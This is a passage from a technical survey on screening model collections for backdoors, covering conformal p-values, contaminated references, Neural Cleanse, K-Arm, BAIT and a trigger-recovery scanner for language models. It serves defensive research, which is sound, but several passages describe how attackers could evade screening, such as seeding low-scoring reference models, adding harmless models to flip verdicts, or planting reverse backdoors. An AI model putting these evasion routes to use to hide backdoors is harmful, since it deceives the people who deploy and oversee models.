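The method depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping a clean suspect with any of the references would not change the joint distribution of their scores. In practice, the references need the same mix of architectures, datasets and training recipes as the clean models in the collection, because a change of architecture alone can shift every score. For example, a hundred ResNets that the screener trained are not suitable references for models that other people fine-tuned on their own data.

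When most models in a collection are clean, the suspects' p-values can be used to check whether the reference models match the collection. The p-values should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with about 50 of 1,000 below 0.05. If 300 are below 0.05, the references are much more likely to be mismatched than the collection is to contain 250 backdoored models.

The references must also go through the same procedure as the suspects. If the screener fits the scoring rule to the references, they will look more ordinary than new clean models, and the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues therefore use one part of the clean data to build the scoring rule and another to calibrate it. The screener can instead decompose references and suspects together, provided the scores don't depend on which models are references. Each clean suspect still gets a valid p-value, but Bates and colleagues'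 proof for Benjamini-Hochberg assumes a scoring rule fixed beforehand.

All suspects share one set of references, so their p-values are dependent. If the set happens to contain unusually low scores, every suspect's p-value is lower. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid under this kind of positive dependence. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values and which a screener might use to check whether a batch contains any backdoors. With three times as many suspects as references, a Fisher test at the 5% level falsely flags 20.5% of clean batches.

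The guarantee also holds only on average over the reference sets the screener might have drawn. The real false positive rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution around the target. With a 5% target, the real rate has a 14% chance of being above 10% if there are 19 references, and about a 9% chance of being above 8% if there are 99.

Bates and colleagues also provide adjusted p-values that are valid for the screener's particular reference set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 1,000 references, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. Flagging ten suspects in 1,000 would then take about 4,600 references instead of 999.

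### A certified detector

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) combines this kind of calibration with a proof that its detector will catch certain attacks. The detector takes one correctly classified image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records how often the model chooses each class. It then averages each class's frequency over the images, and the largest average is the model's score.

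In a clean model with four classes, each noisy image mostly keeps its own class, so each class's average is close to 0.25. A backdoor whose trigger changes the image only slightly brings the target class close to every image, so noise will push some images into that class. If the target's own image keeps its class and the other three go to the target 20% of the time, the target's average rises to (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.4.

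To get references, Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 clean models of the same architecture on a small set of clean data. The proof says that the detector is certain to catch an attack if

Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(*s*)].

Δ is the size of the largest change the trigger makes to any test image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *s* is the reference score that a suspect must exceed. π, the trigger's robustness, is the lowest probability, among the test images, that a triggered image still goes to the target class after the noise is added. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 1, π = 0.95 and *s* = 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.645 + 0.253, or about 1.9. The 4-by-4 white patch on a black corner of a digit changes 16 pixels from 0 to 1, so its size is 4, and the guarantee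 does not cover it.

A screener can't check the condition for a given suspect, because only the attacker knows the trigger. A passing score rules out only attacks with small, robust triggers, so the model may still contain a backdoor of another kind.

The second guarantee concerns false alarms. Xiang and colleagues' references learn from less data than real models do, which tends to raise their scores. The proof needs this to be true in general, so that the references are stricter judges than real clean models would be, and the score distributions on all four image collections support it. A few references score so high that they would hide real backdoors, so the method has an option to discard the top scores. Discarding them is costly. With many references, the limit on the false positive rate approaches

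α + (1 − α)β,

where α is the nominal level and β is the share discarded. At α = 5%, discarding a fifth of the references raises the limit from 5% to 24%.

The experiments show this trade-off. Against faint random triggers of size 0.75 or less, the detector caught 100% of the attacks on German traffic signs, guaranteed detection for 98%, and raised no false alarms. On Tiny-ImageNet, it caught 72% and guaranteed detection for 40%, with a false positive rate of 10%. Against an ordinary square patch on traffic signs, it caught 90% but guaranteed detection for only 15%. On CIFAR-10, discarding a fifth of the references raised detection of the square patch from 50% to 75%, but also raised the false positive rate from 0% to 25%. In a collection of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, a 25% false positive rate would produce about 250 false alarms.

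The detector cannot catch WaNet, an attack that applies the same slight warp to every image, so the pixel changes differ from image to image. Xiang and colleagues also leave out models with several triggers or target classes. Their p-value omits the extra 1 in the numerator of the conformal formula, so it can be zero. With ten references and none discarded, a test at a nominal 5% could have a false positive rate of 1/11, or 9%.

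### Backdoored models among the references

A screener who takes references from a public repository can't be sure that they are all clean. Hidden backdoored references usually cause missed detections rather than false alarms. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that if hidden outliers tend to score higher than the genuine references, the false positive rate falls below its target and the test loses power.

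Even slight contamination of the reference set can ruin a screening. Suppose 10 of 999 references are backdoored and score about as high as the 10 backdoored suspects. About five of those references will outscore a typical backdoored suspect, giving it a p-value of 0.006. At a 10% false discovery rate, Benjamini-Hochberg would flag a model with that p-value in a batch of 1,000 only if it flagged at least 60 models in total, so it would probably miss all 10 backdoored suspects.

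Removing the highest-scoring references without checking them makes things worse in the other direction, because some of them are clean models that happen to score high. Bashari and colleagues measured this on six sets of images, with a target false positive rate of 1% and 5% of the references contaminated:

| References | False positive rate | Detections, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, no cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
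| Top 5% removed unchecked | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Top 50 checked, real outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Random 50 checked, only clean ones kept | 0% | 0 |
| All outliers removed | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Checking the 50 most suspicious-looking references recovered most of the loss. Using only 50 fully checked references detected nothing, because 50 references can't produce a p-value below 1/51. The experiments used images, but the same arithmetic applies to models, so a screener with time to examine 50 references closely should start with the ones that look most suspicious.

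An attacker can reverse the effect by uploading many models designed to score unusually low. If the screener uses them as references, ordinary clean models will look suspicious by comparison. The many false alarms could hide a real backdoor or lead the screener to raise the threshold.

Labeling errors among the backdoored references matter too. NIST warned that the bug in its first round also affected two models in the training set, which are labeled "poisoned" but have no trigger. If the rule flags any suspect that correlates with a backdoored reference, one mislabeled clean model could cause many clean suspects to be flagged.

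### When the rest of the batch changes the verdict

Backdoored models in the batch do the most harm when a method uses the batch itself to define what is normal. Suppose a screener flags models whose average similarity to the rest of a batch of 20 is below 0.9. Two models have a similarity of 0.95 if both are clean or both contain the same backdoor, and 0.85 otherwise. If three models share a backdoor, they average 0.86 and the clean models average 0.93, so the rule flags only the backdoored models. If 12 share it, they average 0.91 and the eight clean models average 0.89, so the rule flags only the clean models. Including a few models known to be clean would reveal this reversal, because the rule would flag them.

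Adding harmless models to the batch can also change verdicts. A correlation between two models with a p-value of 0.00001 is significant under Bonferroni in a batch of 38, where the limit is 0.00007. The same correlation between the same two models is not significant in a batch of 200, which has 19,900 pairs and a limit of 0.0000025.

Benjamini-Hochberg results can change even more abruptly. In a batch of 1,000, the ten suspects that scored higher than all 999 references each have a p-value of 0.001. Their limit is also exactly 0.001, so the procedure flags all ten. Adding 100 unremarkable models lowers the limit to about 0.0009, and the procedure then flags none of them. An attacker could cause this deliberately by uploading harmless models. Using more than the minimum number of references makes this less likely. The screener should also decide in advance which models form a batch, and keep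 earlier flags open until someone has investigated them.

Leave-one-out runs measure how fragile a verdict is. The screener removes each model in turn, repeats the whole analysis and notes which of the other verdicts change. A suspect that stays flagged in all 37 runs that include it is a better candidate for investigation than one whose flag disappears when a single other model is removed. But removing one model at a time reveals little about large groups. If 12 models come from one supplier, removing one leaves 11 that will still dominate the batch, so the screener should also leave out all the models from each supplier or base model at once.

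The screener can test the whole procedure, including the threshold, by planting models whose status is known. The simplest test is to screen a batch of only clean models, which should produce no more flags than the chosen error rate allows. The screener can also hide clean models in the real batch, without using them as references, and count how many get flagged. Even if none of twenty planted clean models is flagged, the result is consistent with a false positive rate of 17%, so this check can expose a badly wrong threshold but can't confirm a very strict one.

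Planting backdoored models in the collection shows whether the method can detect any there. Testers should add them one or two at a time, with different triggers, because a large group with the same trigger would be easier to detect than the lone backdoored model that a mostly clean collection is likely to contain.

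## Testing flagged models one at a time, and what each stage costs

A batch screen flags suspect models but doesn't supply a trigger to try on them. Trigger inversion searches for one, using only the suspect model and a few clean inputs. It takes far more computing time per model than the batch screen, so a screener with a large collection will usually want to run it on the flagged models first.

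### Neural Cleanse: one candidate trigger per class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean digit classifier label every picture as a 9 takes a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor with 9 as its target. The method therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to a given class, and repeats the search for every class.

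A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ.

For class *t*, the search adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise

Σ*L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λΣ*m*,

where the first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the pixels. *L* is the cross-entropy, so the first term falls as more images go to class *t*. The second term penalises large masks. The software changes λ during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

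Every class ends up with a patch that works, even in a clean model, so the evidence of a backdoor is one patch that is much smaller than the others, not a high success rate. Wang and colleagues measure how far each patch's size is from the median size, then divide that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance. They treat a class as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and the result is above 2.

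Suppose the ten patches in a digit classifier have sizes of 12, 55, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 75, 80 and 90 pixels. The median is 66.5 and the median distance from it is 7.5, which scales to 11.1, so the first patch scores 54.5/11.1, or 4.9. The second scores 1.0. The last scores 2.1, but the test ignores it because it is larger than the median.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored networks scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. But in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. If patch sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of uninfected classes would fall below the threshold by chance, or 29 in this network. The clean version of the network had no such outliers, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. Even so, a fixed threshold of 2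 is risky for models with many classes.

The search took 14.6 seconds per class on that network, or 5.2 hours in total. To save time, Wang and colleagues stopped all the searches early, then finished only those for the 100 most promising classes, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. The shortened process took 1.3 hours and still found the backdoor.

Finding a trigger that works on only one source class requires a separate search for each ordered pair of classes. The face recogniser has 1.6 million such pairs, which at 14.6 seconds each would take 278 days to search.

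### K-Arm: choosing which searches to continue

Stopping trigger optimisation early can discard the true target class. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that after brief optimisation, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of backdoored TrojAI models. With more optimisation, this rose to about 90%.

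K-Arm therefore keeps every search open and divides the time among them. A model with *N* classes has *N* searches for triggers that work on all classes and *N*(*N* − 1) for triggers that work on one source class, which makes *N*² altogether. K-Arm gives each search two rounds of optimisation, then repeatedly picks one to continue. Seven times in ten, on average, it picks the search with the highest value of

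(*M*₁ − *M*)/*T* + β/*M*,

where *M*₁ is the size of the first working trigger, *M* is the current size, *T* is the time spent so far and β is 100,000. The first term rewards fast shrinking and the second rewards small triggers. The rest of the time it picks at random, so a search that started badly gets another chance. The printed formula has *M* and *M*₁ the other way round, which would penalise progress.

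K-Arm avoids most of the searches with a quick pre-screening step. Poisoning tends to make the target class score fairly high even on clean images of other classes, a side effect close to the one behind the final-layer signature of Fields and colleagues. K-Arm keeps a class as a possible universal target only if it ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. In ImageNet classifiers, this cut the 1,000 candidate classes to 20.

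The table gives the average time per model on TrojAI's first four rounds, with the ROC-AUC in brackets. It leaves out models with colour-filter triggers, which some rival methods did not support.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 624 s (0.73) | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s | over 30,000 s |
| K-Arm | 276 s (0.90) | 1,957 s (0.77) | 1,740 s (0.80) | 1,624 s (0.81) |
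| K-Arm with pre-screening | – | 141 s (0.76) | 166 s (0.80) | 111 s (0.79) |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry test | – | 341 s (0.89) | 291 s (0.91) | 204 s (0.89) |

K-Arm took 56% less time than Neural Cleanse in the first round. In the other rounds, where the models had more classes, it took at least 93% less time without pre-screening and about 99% less with it. Shen and colleagues also claim that K-Arm was 4.8 to 10.8 times faster than the fastest rival in rounds 2 to 4, but those figures are for the version without the symmetry test. The version with the test, which gave their best accuracy, was 2.6 to 4.9 times faster.

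An attacker can weaken the pre-screening by training the model to give the target class low scores on clean images. In a test with ten CIFAR-10 models, this cut K-Arm's detection accuracy from 100% to 70%. But it also cut the models' accuracy on clean images from 80% to 71%, a drop large enough that a buyer would probably notice.

### What a recovered trigger can prove

The screener can add a recovered trigger to images that weren't used in the search and count how many change class. Anyone else with the model can repeat the test. A batch score can't be checked this way, because a high correlation with other models doesn't predict what the suspect model will do on any particular input.

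A recovered trigger can work without looking like the attacker's. For a digit classifier, Wang and colleagues recovered a working patch of 12 pixels where the attacker had used 16. For a face recogniser with a TrojanNN backdoor, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered one, which also worked, covered 311 in a different part of the picture.

A recovered trigger can also help repair the network. Wang and colleagues stamped recovered triggers on a fifth of a small training sample, kept the correct labels and retrained each network for one pass through the sample. The attacker's trigger then worked less than 7% of the time in all six networks. Retraining on clean images alone left it working more than 93% of the time in the four networks whose backdoors came from poisoned training data.

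Even a small trigger that works on new images doesn't prove that someone attacked the model, because natural backdoors have the same effect. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show them together. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger.

Shen and colleagues found a natural backdoor in a clean TrojAI model that classified artificial traffic signs. Two of its classes looked alike, and adding a small patch resembling the central symbol of one class to images of the other made the model classify them as the first. Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored.

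The symmetry test compares the patch that turns class A into class B with the patch that turns B into A. If the first patch is small only because the two classes look alike, which is called a natural backdoor, the second should be small too. A planted trigger usually works in one direction, so the reverse patch has to be much larger. Adding this test raised the ROC-AUC by 0.10 to 0.13 in rounds 2 to 4, which gives a rough idea of how many earlier errors came from natural backdoors. It also roughly doubled the scanning time. An attacker could probably evade the test by planting a second backdoor in the opposite direction.

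Language models have natural backdoors too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that "magnificent" legitimately pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". A search for triggers has to exclude such words, and the paper's method needs clean prompts for each possible answer to identify them.

Whether a natural backdoor counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the screening. It does for someone looking for attackers, but someone deciding whether to put the model in a car may want to reject the model anyway.

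### Triggers that inversion misses

Neural Cleanse works only if the planted trigger is small compared with the patches that would change every image to one of the other classes. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues detected white squares up to about 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, but larger ones no longer stood out. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, where changing every image to one chosen class takes a larger patch.

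Complicated patterns were less of a problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels and detected the backdoor in all four networks they tried.

The test can miss backdoors when a model has several target classes. In the digit example, suppose five of the ten classes have backdoors and the patch sizes are 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 65, 68, 70, 75 and 80. The median is now 41.5 and the median distance from it is 27, so the smallest patch scores 0.7 and the model passes. Wang and colleagues could detect up to three infected classes out of ten on MNIST and eight out of 43 on traffic signs. With more infected classes than that, the searches still recovered the right triggers, so a person looking at the patches could have spotted them.

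When a network has several triggers for one target class, the search returns only one of them, and a repair based on that one leaves the others working. For a traffic-sign network with nine triggers, Wang and colleagues had to search and retrain three times to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%.

A mask is also a poor description of a trigger that recolours or warps the whole picture. Later methods change what they search for:

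- *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* drops the mask and minimises the changes to individual pixels directly.
- *DISTIL* (2025) searches with the help of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and needs no clean images.
- *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) looks for a change in the network's activations, so it does not assume a particular way of adding the trigger to the picture. The drawback is that a tester can't paste a change in activations onto an image.

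### Searching a language model for the attacker's text

A classifier has a fixed list of possible targets, but a language model can produce any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token targets. The trigger is also hard to optimise, because tokens can't change gradually as pixel colours can.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) avoids this by searching for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. If the target text is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the poisoned examples teach the model to write it after the trigger. They also teach the model that "you" follows "We have kidnapped". Hardly any other training text starts that way, so the model makes the same prediction without the trigger.

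Their analysis puts a rough lower bound on this effect. Suppose the model produces the whole target, *m* tokens long, with probability α when the trigger is present. If the target text appears only in the poisoned examples, the share of poisoned data almost cancels out of their formula. The probability of the correct token at position *t*, given the correct tokens before it but no trigger, is then at least about

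α^((*t* + 1)/*m*).

For α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, the bound is 0.78 at the last position. Its derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, and the measured probabilities sometimes fall below it.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts. The answers usually soon diverge because the prompts ask for different things, but they converge if the token begins the attacker's text. The Q-score is the average probability, over the 20 prompts, of the tokens in the resulting text, and BAIT bases its verdict on the highest score.

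Always taking the most likely next token can make the search go wrong. In the kidnapping example, with 20 prompts, "have" had an average probability of 0.17 after "We", behind "are" at 0.26. With 300 prompts or more, "have" rose to 0.68. BAIT handles this without more prompts. When several tokens have similar probabilities, it tries the best few and keeps the one whose continuation is most probable. When the probabilities are spread very widely, it abandons that first word. These shortcuts matter because checking five options at every step took more than 4,000 seconds on a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

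BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 language models with eight architectures and six kinds of attack, while five trigger-inversion methods adapted to language models averaged 0.61. BAIT also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's round 19.

BAIT did less well in later tests by another team. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on backdoored models they had trained themselves. They report detection rates of 92% on Phi-4-mini, 77% on Llama-3.1-8B and 43% on a small distilled Qwen model. On a tiny Gemma model, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. The paper lists 12, 12 and 6 models for the first three, but the rates fit 12 out of 13, 10 out of 13 and 3 out of 7, so each rate may also count one clean model.

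Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often returned text with a higher Q-score than the attacker's. Ordinary models have many stock phrases, which are the text equivalent of natural backdoors. A second language model then has to classify the recovered text as suspicious or not, which works better when the text is a threat than when it is an advertisement.

BAIT assumes that the attacker wants one fixed text. If a backdoor instead makes a model write insecure code, or shift to a sales pitch worded differently each time, there may be no single continuation to find.

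### Recovering triggers that a model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published their own scanner in February 2026. It takes advantage of the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, and of backdoored ones to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It needs only the model's files and works as follows:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
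2. Group similar outputs and collect strings that recur within the largest group.
3. Put pieces of these strings, 2, 5 or 10 tokens long, in front of ordinary prompts. Look for pieces that make the output more predictable and unlike the usual answer, and that the rest of the prompt mostly ignores in the model's attention layers. Keep the best ten.
4. Add each of the ten to 24 further prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

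The first two steps search text the model has already produced instead of the whole vocabulary. The last step confirms the suspicion by running the model with a specific trigger and recording the result.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a hateful sentence when the trigger is present, and five of six that write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the false positive rate could still be as high as 25%. When the scanner missed a backdoored model, either the second step had eliminated the trigger or the trigger had ranked outside the top ten.

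The recovered trigger does not have to be exact. In many of the models, a few tokens of the original trigger were enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest, a single token activated it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The test covered many models but few backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 fixed-output models themselves, all with the same trigger and output. The last step also needs a way to measure the backdoor's behaviour. For this, they used similarity between answers for the fixed sentence and a code analyser for the insecure code. Another kind of backdoor would need another measure.

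Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested *ICLScan*, a detector for models that the user can reach only through an online service. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, because backdoored models do so more readily than clean ones. Even when they gave ICLScan the attacker's exact output, it detected only 0% to 67% of the backdoored models, depending on the model family.

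### Inversion and labelled models in TrojAI

TrojAI's rounds allow some comparison between inversion and detectors trained on labelled models. The table gives the ROC-AUCs, with a range where a round had results for several trained detectors. Some scores come from the leaderboard and others from researchers' own tests on the released models.

| Round and task | Inversion | Trained on labelled models |
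|---|---|---|
| 1, image classification | 0.91 | 0.59–0.96 |
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.68–0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 0.93 | 0.51–0.75 |
| 19, large language models | 1.00 | – |

The optimised probe images of Kolouri and colleagues scored lowest in round 1, although they had done very well on that group's own models. Shen and colleagues, who ran this test, suggest that the probes failed because the classes differ between TrojAI models and the triggers have little in common.

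When the labelled models matched the suspects, the best trained detectors did as well as inversion or slightly better. In round 13, where the data and triggers changed, inversion did much better. This is a good reason to use inversion as the second stage. It doesn't depend on the labelled models, so a mismatch that causes errors in the first stage won't necessarily affect the second.

Inversion is hard to adapt to new kinds of model. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's teams had to do a lot of work to move any of their techniques to another domain, such as from images to text. Reese and colleagues still consider large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. BAIT got its perfect score by searching for fixed target texts, so its result doesn't contradict their view.

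### Running times

In TEN-GUARD, Hossain and Oates describe their method as about ten times faster than most of its rivals. Their second 2024 paper, on weights, repeats the comparison with the same 100 image classifiers from TrojAI's first round. Shen and colleagues measured times on models from that round too. The table converts all of these to seconds per 100 models:

| Method | TEN-GUARD | Paper on weights | Shen and colleagues |
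|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decomposition with IVA | 198 | – | – |
| Joint decomposition with PARAFAC2 | 241 | – | – |
| Decomposed weights and random forest | – | 809 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 2,117 | 5,234 | 62,400 |
| K-Arm | 2,157 | 1,342 | 29,000 |

Reported times for the same method vary widely. Neural Cleanse is 2.5 times slower in Hossain and Oates's second paper than in their first, while K-Arm is 1.6 times faster. K-Arm took its inventors 290 seconds per model on NIST's server, compared with 13 to 22 seconds in Hossain and Oates's papers. Differences in hardware, settings and time limits could all contribute. If Hossain and Oates stopped the searches early, that might also explain why K-Arm detected fewer backdoors in their tests than on the leaderboard.

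The ranking of the methods by speed is more reliable than the ratios between their running times. Joint decomposition is faster in every comparison, but its advantage over K-Arm ranges from 9 times in the first paper to 1.7 times in the second, which decomposes weights. Hossain and Oates don't say whether their times include processing the 1,000 labelled models, and they don't count the time spent training those models.

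### When the labelled models pay for themselves

The labelled models are a fixed cost, which the screener can spread over all later screenings. If preparing them takes *F* seconds, testing one model by inversion takes *s* seconds and testing it by batch screening takes *b* seconds, batch screening saves time overall after

*n* = *F*/(*s* − *b*)

models. Suppose the screener trains 1,000 labelled models at ten minutes each, which makes *F* 600,000 seconds, or about a week on one machine. With the times from TEN-GUARD, *s* is 21.2 seconds for Neural Cleanse and *b* is 2.0 seconds for IVA, so the break-even point is about 31,000 models. Few people will ever screen that many of one kind.

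Using other figures for inversion changes the answer completely. The table also includes a smaller set of 50 labelled models, which is how many Huster and colleagues estimate their linear detector needs. The figures for that set are based on the assumption that this detector is as fast as IVA.

| Time to invert one model | Break-even, 1,000 labelled models | Break-even, 50 labelled models |
|---|---|---|
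| 21 s (Neural Cleanse, TEN-GUARD) | 31,000 | 1,600 |
| 290 s (K-Arm, TrojAI leaderboard) | 2,100 | 100 |
| 30,000 s (Neural Cleanse, models with many classes) | 20 | 1 |

Ten minutes is also a guess. A small digit classifier trains in less time, while fine-tuning a language model with billions of parameters can take hours. If suitable labelled models already exist, as they do for TrojAI's own architectures, the fixed computing time drops to almost nothing.

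### Screening first and inverting second

A screener can combine the two methods by inverting only the models that the batch screen flags. If the batch screen takes *b* seconds per model, inversion takes *s*, and the share flagged is *f*, the combination takes an average of *b* + *fs* seconds per model. This is faster than inverting every model as long as *f* is less than 1 − *b*/*s*. With the TEN-GUARD times, that limit is 91%, so even a batch screen that wrongly flags many clean models saves time.

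In the earlier collection of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, IVA would flag about 194 given its error rates. Screening takes 1,980 seconds, and running Neural Cleanse on the flagged models takes about 4,100 more. The total is about 6,100 seconds, compared with 21,200 for running Neural Cleanse on all 1,000. If K-Arm replaced Neural Cleanse and ran at its leaderboard speed, the two stages would take 16 hours instead of 81.

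The first stage misses one or two of the ten backdoored models, and the second never sees them. The second stage makes mistakes as well. On TrojAI's ResNet50 test models, Hossain and Oates measured an accuracy of 73% for Neural Cleanse and 86% for K-Arm. If each method is equally accurate on clean and backdoored models, and its errors are unrelated to IVA's, the expected results are:

| Procedure | Time | Backdoored models flagged, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 990 |
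|---|---|---|---|
| IVA only | 2,000 s | 8.6 | 186 |
| Neural Cleanse on all models | 21,200 s | 7.3 | 267 |
| IVA, then Neural Cleanse | 6,100 s | 6.3 | 50 |
| IVA, then K-Arm | 6,200 s | 7.4 | 26 |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also misses one or two more backdoored models. With K-Arm, 22% of the models still flagged are backdoored, up from 4.4% after IVA alone. About 33 models remain, few enough for a person to inspect each recovered trigger.

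A model that passes the second stage may still have a backdoor, because its trigger may be too large or of a kind that the search can't represent. A flagged model with no recovered trigger should rank below one with a working trigger but above models that neither stage flagged.

Since inversion takes most of the time, the time budget can set the first threshold. With 24 hours on one machine and 290 seconds per inversion, the screener can invert about 290 models after the batch screen. It then makes sense to invert the 290 highest-scoring models instead of only the 194 that pass a significance test, because the extra 96 may include one of the backdoored models that the first stage would otherwise have missed.

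### Larger batches and new arrivals

Joint analysis takes more computation per model as the batch grows. A batch of 100 models has 4,950 pairs to compare, and a batch of 1,000 has 499,500, about 100 times as many. Half a million correlations on lists of 2,000 numbers take about two billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. The decomposition is the greater concern, because common versions of IVA handle a *K*-by-*K* matrix for each source, and inverting such a matrix takes about eight times as long when *K* doubles. The two-stage example was therefore optimistic in assuming that IVA's time per model stays the same at 1,000 models.

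Splitting the collection into ten random batches of 100 reduces the number of pairs to 49,500. But if 10 of the 1,000 models are backdoored, each of those 10 has a 39% chance of being the only one in its batch. It would then have no other backdoored model to correlate with, unless every batch included labelled backdoored references.

A joint decomposition has to run again to include new models. If a run on 100 models takes 198 seconds, rerunning it for one new model also takes 198 seconds, compared with 21 for Neural Cleanse in the same paper. The rerun is faster than inversion with Neural Cleanse only if at least ten new models share it. Inversion with K-Arm takes 290 seconds at its leaderboard speed, so the rerun is faster than K-Arm even for one new model.

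A screener who receives a few models a week could let them accumulate, as long as nobody uses them in the meantime. A trained detector avoids this wait. Kolouri and colleagues' detector took 0.1 seconds per model on NIST's server, but it was barely better than chance on those models.
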